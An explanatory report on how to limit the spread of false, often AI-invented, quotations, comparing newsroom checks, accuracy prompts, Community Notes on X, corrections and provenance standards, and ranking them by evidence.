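An experiment could test the full notice by showing three groups a false quotation, followed by a bare denial, the full notice or no correction. A fourth group would never see the quotation. A week later, the researchers would ask everyone whether the speaker said the words and what they think of the speaker. The second question is needed to detect the kind of damage to reputation that Thorson found.

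## Which measures reduce the spread of a false quotation

A correction cannot remove copies that people have already made. How much a measure can limit the spread of a false quotation therefore depends heavily on whether it acts before publication, while readers are sharing the quotation, or after it has spread.

### Why timing matters so much

Suppose that an article's views halve every day. The share of all its views that are still to come after *t* days is

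$$r(t) = 2^{-t}$$

A correction after one day can reach half of all views, and one after three days can reach 12.5 percent. A correction after 17 days, the delay at the New York Times, can reach about eight views in a million.

Suppose a correction prevents a share *e* of the copies that people would otherwise still make. If copying keeps pace with views, the correction prevents *e* × *r*(*t*) of all copies. A correction that prevents half of later copies and appears within an hour stops about 49 percent of the total, while one that prevents all later copies but appears after three days stops 12.5 percent.

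Views eventually stop halving, though, because the article stays in the newspaper's archive, where search engines send readers to it and AI assistants can find it and repeat the quotation. If the archive brings in 100 views a day, another 36,500 will follow in the year after the correction, instead of the eight expected from continued halving. These late readers matter especially because someone who looks up a quotation months later may well want to use it. A correction after 17 days misses almost everyone who read the article as news, but it can still stop the next reporter from repeating the quotation.

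### Before publication

Editors need to check every quotation, because some false ones don't look suspicious. Rosenbaum says AI's early errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere and quotations without a source, were easy to spot. His editors caught the obvious errors in *The Future of Truth* but missed some that read smoothly.

The most direct check is to search a transcript for the quoted words or play the recording. This takes minutes if the quotation comes with a date and an occasion. Nobody has measured how many false quotations this check catches in a newsroom, but it should rarely miss an invented one.

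The main objection to an exact search is that it also flags genuine quotations, which often differ slightly from the recording. In Lehrer's comparison, 40 percent of the quotations in national publications were not verbatim. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 quotations, five are fabricated, and 40 percent of the genuine ones are inexact. An exact search flags the five fabrications and 398 genuine quotations. Only about one flag in 80 points to a fabrication, so editors would soon ignore the flags.

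A better method is to search for one or two distinctive words and read the passage around them. An editor who searches the council transcript for "swim" will find either something like the remark credited to Mayor Pratt or nothing. If only 2 percent of genuine quotations fail this looser search, the editor has 20 false alarms to check along with the five fabrications. Reading the passage is essential because a fabrication can contain a real phrase, as the one credited to Lee McIntyre did.

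If there is no recording, the reporter can ask the speaker. Rosenbaum now does this, and confirmed Kara Swisher's new quotation with her by text message. This takes little effort, but waiting for a reply is hard on a daily deadline, and it is impossible if the speaker has died. Speakers may also disown genuine remarks that embarrass them or approve invented ones they like. If the expert is invented, as "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" was, whoever answers the messages has every reason to confirm the quotation. The reporter should contact the person through an employer or professional register, not the address in the original email.

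#### Automatic checks

Software can compare a quotation with its source at almost no cost once it has the right document. It makes many more mistakes when it also has to find the document. In two of the audits of scholarly references, only 29 percent and 6 percent, respectively, of the references that software flagged proved invalid, and the software missed some fabricated references.

A language model may help find the right page or the right minute of a video, but an ordinary text search should compare the quotation with the source, because models sometimes approve quotations that are not on the cited page. The check should accept only the original speech or document as a match. Otherwise the software may count a copy of the false quotation on another news site as confirmation.

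#### Rules about AI

Newsrooms can also restrict the use of AI tools. In *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, the journalist Pugliese reprints a reminder that the Times sent after the Poilievre error. The reminder bars freelancers from submitting anything that "contains content generated, modified or enhanced by gen-A.I. tools" and from putting their material into such tools. They may still use AI for general brainstorming.

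A ban on AI is easy to announce, but it takes away useful tools and does not detect violations. The false Poilievre quotation came from a bureau chief, not a freelancer. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) describes how the Australian site Crikey had a strict policy but still published several articles by a writer who had used ChatGPT for editing. Crikey later removed the articles for that reason.

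### At the moment of sharing

#### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether something is true before they share it. It can work even when no one has noticed the fabrication.

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports the largest trials. One involved 33 million Facebook users. Over three weeks, Facebook showed some of them messages about accuracy, such as tips for thinking critically before sharing, in place of an average of about three ads each. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own software had flagged it.

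Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first prompt reduced the share who did so in the next hour by 2.6 percent, from about 219 to about 213 in every 10,000. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect.

In a trial on Twitter, people saw about three prompts a day for at least eight days. Among active users who had recently shared low-quality content, the chance of sharing more of it fell by 3.7 to 6.3 percent. The trial classified posts by the quality of the websites they linked to, so it would have counted an invented quotation in a respected newspaper as good content.

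The prompt seems to have little effect on genuine posts. On Facebook, the number of misinformation posts fell by about 2.9 percent in the hour after the prompt, while the number of other posts fell by 0.6 percent, which could be due to chance. *Good news or bad news?*, a much smaller experiment with 40 high school students, found that a prompt lowered their average willingness to share false headlines from 3.85 to 3.29, but also lowered their willingness to share true ones from 3.80 to 3.44. The prompt made the students more cautious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

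Other researchers had doubted that accuracy prompts work on conservatives. Supporters and critics of the method tested this together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, which pooled data on 27,828 people from 21 studies. Prompts improved the quality of what Republicans were willing to share in all 70 versions of the analysis, although the benefit differed by party for prompts that asked people to judge a single headline. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes the effect as small on average, absent in some studies, and weaker for a single prompt than for several.

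Field trials can also give misleading results. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) showed Twitter users a video on how to recognize emotional manipulation and found no meaningful change in what they shared. But only about 7.5 percent of the people they targeted could have seen the video. Even if it had cut misinformation sharing by 5 percent among viewers, the average drop across everyone targeted would have been less than 0.4 percent. They also found that different time windows could produce significant effects in opposite directions. The one-hour effect on Facebook therefore deserves some caution, although that trial was much larger and tracked when each person received the prompt.

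Accuracy prompts reduce sharing only to the extent that people already think the content is inaccurate, which is the biggest objection to using them against false quotations. They should work better against an outrageous quotation that somebody requested from a chatbot than against a plausible one that the chatbot invented by accident. They also take up advertising space on platforms, and users may start to ignore them, which the Twitter trial tried to prevent by using 50 different videos.

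#### Friction

Platforms can also interrupt people who are about to share a post. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), participants who had said they would share disinformation saw a message and could then continue or cancel. Messages designed to distract them from their emotional reaction stopped more people than existing kinds of message did. But participants only said what they would do, and on a real platform the extra step would also annoy people sharing something true.

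A more targeted prompt might display a question such as "Where did Pratt say this?" whenever someone posts a quotation with a name attached. The question would draw attention to the source, which people need to check the quotation, without suggesting that the quotation is false. Nobody has tested such a prompt.

#### Warning labels and AI labels

The main drawback of a warning label is that someone must first identify the quotation as false. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), people trust labels that explain what is wrong more than simple flags such as "Checked by fact-checkers". Labels also have to be accurate. In *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of intervention on three platforms and found that the benefit disappeared when the interventions made errors.

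Labels saying that AI made something are a poor substitute, because an AI-written article can quote people accurately. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate even when they were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Disclosure can also be too general to help. Rosenbaum acknowledged in his book that he had used AI, but readers still could not tell from this which quotations to doubt.

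General warnings can also make people doubt genuine quotations. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and Zhang, 2024) found that widely used measures lowered belief in false claims but also made people more skeptical overall. If one quotation in 200 is false, a warning that any quotation might be fake casts doubt on 199 genuine ones for each false one.

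### After the quotation has spread

#### Links to fact-checks on Facebook

In *Rumor Cascades*, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied what happened when Facebook users replied to a rumor with a link to Snopes, a fact-checking website. They collected 249,035 such comments from July and August 2013, posted under photos that people had shared about 62 million times in all.

People were 4.4 times as likely to delete their copy of a false rumor if it had received a Snopes link. The comparison controlled for differences between rumors, but people with more argumentative friends might delete more posts even without a link. Fewer than four in every 1,000 copies of a false rumor received a link, so most copies stayed up.

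The links did little to stop further sharing. Friggeri and colleagues found that, among false copies that received a link within a day, 51.9 percent of further shares came after the link. Sharing dipped just after the link appeared, but the link had little lasting effect. The median link arrived 1.3 hours after a copy went up, and the median further share came at 1.9 hours. About half of the sharing would therefore have come after the link even if nobody had read it.

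The study also shows why a late correction can still be useful. One post claimed that a month with five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays comes only once every 823 years and promised money to anyone who passed it on. It almost disappeared for long periods and then came back, sometimes naming a different month. A quotation that nobody has shared for months could return in the same way, and people who looked it up could then find the correction.

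Another problem with corrections is that they are dull. A rumor that Facebook would start charging its users produced 12.7 million copies. Factual warnings about the hoax got about 5,000, while the three most popular parodies got more than 8.6 million. But parody is a risky remedy for a false quotation because it usually attributes more invented words to the speaker.

#### Community Notes on X

Community Notes, the volunteer-written corrections that appear on X once raters with differing views find them helpful, reduce the spread of the posts that get them. In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts fell by 46.1 percent and views by 13.5 percent after a note appeared, but by 11.6 and 5.5 percent over a post's whole life. The reductions were smaller when the note appeared later and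 when the post contained only text, as many posts with false quotations do.

Delay explains most of the gap between the 46.1 percent reduction in reposts after a note appears and the 11.6 percent reduction overall. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites evidence that notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. If a note can affect only the remaining 20 percent of reposts and prevents 46.1 percent of those, it prevents about 9 percent of the total, close to the measured 11.6 percent. Even a note that stopped all later reposts could prevent only 20 percent of the total. If a note appeared after a fifth of the engagement and still prevented 46.1 percent of later reposts, it would prevent about 37 percent of the total.

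Researchers have measured the delay in several ways:

- Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that posts got their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours. Notes that volunteers wrote later were also less likely to appear.
- Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours and reports that only 9 percent of notes ever appear.
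- ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, examined false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. Only 10 percent of the widely seen claims it sampled got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

Few misleading posts get a note, which may explain an apparent conflict in the research. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes a study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61 percent. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, a later paper by the same researchers, found no evidence that introducing the system had reduced engagement with misleading posts overall. Laprevotte cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never show one. If the other 9 percent each lose 11.6 percent of their reposts, the total falls by about 1 percent,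 which would be hard to detect. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since popular posts are more likely to get the ratings required for a note to appear.

A platform could alert checkers sooner by watching for a surge of fact-checking comments. According to *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), ordinary users had posted such a comment before the first visible Community Note on 99.5 percent of the misleading posts studied. By the time volunteers typically wrote the first note, these posts had an average of 70 fact-checking comments, compared with about 9 on posts that never drew a note. Partisans could abuse this system by calling a genuine quotation fake, so the comments should prompt a check but not decide its result.

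#### Making notes faster

X began letting AI programs write notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system for X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes shown each day has since risen by 86 percent. One program wrote 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear.

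AI writers remove only part of the delay. The program receives posts in several lists, grouped by how many users have asked for a note. The median post was about three hours old when it joined the largest list and ten hours old when it joined the smallest. After that, a note still needs about ten ratings before it appears.

Like a reporter, an AI writer could be fooled by false confirmation. If it searches the web for the Pratt quotation and finds only the newspaper that invented the quotation, it may conclude that the post needs no correction. Miller and colleagues did not test the program on false quotations separately.

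Laprevotte proposes speeding up the decision instead. X would publish a note once its ratings were at least as strong as those of five already published notes and it passed safeguards against a few hostile votes. Applied to past data on 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 39 percent more notes. Notes that X did publish would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner. The average gain was higher, at 9.3 hours, because the slowest notes gained the most.

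Under the faster publication rule, five established accounts in Laprevotte's tests could get 17.7 percent of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0 percent under X's current system. One account could block only 5.6 percent, down from 24.4 percent. The rule would therefore make it harder to suppress a note that exposes a false quotation, but easier to attach a false note to a genuine one.

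Notes can also have side effects. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) describes evidence that notes lead to angrier replies and can bring more likes and followers to the accounts they correct. Slaughter and colleagues found that late notes can revive interest in posts that people had stopped reading. A note on an old post containing a false quotation might therefore do more harm than good.

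#### Correcting the original page

This objection applies much less to the article where the quotation first appeared, because readers who find that article in an archive are already seeing the false words. The publisher should correct the page, keep it at the same address and ask outlets that reprinted the article to do the same. If the publisher deletes the page instead, as Ars Technica did, people who search for the quotation may find copies but no correction at the original address.

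This costs a newspaper little money, though it is embarrassing. Its main weakness is that it does not reach screenshots, printed copies or sites that ignore the request. It also depends on someone at the newspaper reading complaints. With a staffed address for corrections, the Times might have corrected the Poilievre quotation two weeks sooner. Nobody has measured how much a corrected page reduces later copying, or how reliably AI assistants notice the correction.

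### Provenance standards

Provenance standards record where a digital file came from. The best known, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works in three steps:

1. A camera or editing program creates a record of how it made or changed the file.
2. The program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the record and the code with a secret key.
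3. A viewer's software recomputes the code and checks the signature. If someone has altered the file without updating the record, the codes no longer match.

A provenance record can show that a recording of a speech came from a particular broadcaster and has not been altered since. Publishers need to adopt new equipment and software to use these records, and a record is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips it out. A missing record does not prove that a file is fake, because most genuine files have none.

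Provenance standards do much less for plain text, since anyone can retype a sentence without its record. Even a valid signature on the whole Times article would have proved that the Times published the words attributed to Poilievre, but not that he said them. Some AI companies hide statistical patterns in their models' text, but a single sentence is usually too short for reliable detection, and paraphrasing can remove the pattern.

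The standards could still help indirectly if councils and broadcasters published signed recordings with searchable transcripts. Reporters could then check quotations against a trustworthy original, and speakers would find it harder to disown what they said. For a typed quotation, the most useful provenance record is still the date, the occasion and a link to the recording.

### Ranking the measures

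Checks before publication rank first on this list, despite having the least direct testing, because they can stop every copy of a false quotation. Even if they caught only one fabrication in four, they would prevent a quarter of all copies, provided the ones they caught were no less likely to spread than the rest. A Community Note prevents about 12 percent of a post's reposts, and only a minority of posts get one.

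| Rank | Measure | Tested or inferred | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the original record before publication | Inferred | Can stop every copy, but nobody has measured its detection rate | Needs a record, and inexact genuine quotations cause false alarms |
| 2 | Confirm the words with the speaker | Inferred | Exposed invented quotations in several known cases | Speakers can disown real words, and impostors will confirm false ones |
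| 3 | Check quotations and references with software | Accuracy tested on references, effect on spread inferred | 6 to 29 percent of flagged references proved invalid in two audits | Needs human follow-up and misses some inventions |
| 4 | Correct the original page quickly and keep it online | Effect on belief tested, effect on spread inferred | Could reach half of all views after one day if views halve daily | Does not reach screenshots or every reprint |
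| 5 | Community Notes | Tested on real posts | 46.1 percent fewer reposts after the note, 11.6 percent over the post's life | Usually late, and most proposed notes never appear |
| 6 | Repeated accuracy prompts | Tested in large trials | 2.6 percent fewer sharers for an hour on Facebook, 3.7 to 6.3 percent on Twitter | Weak against plausible quotations |
| 7 | Fact-check links in comments | Tested on real posts, without random assignment | Copies 4.4 times as likely to disappear, but little lasting effect on sharing | Few copies get a link |
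| 8 | Friction before sharing | Tested only on stated intentions | Some messages stopped more people than others | Slows genuine quotations too |
| 9 | Signed recordings | Inferred | Would give checkers a trustworthy original | Do almost nothing for typed text |
| 10 | General AI labels | Tested on headlines | Lower belief in true and false headlines alike | Cast doubt on genuine quotations |
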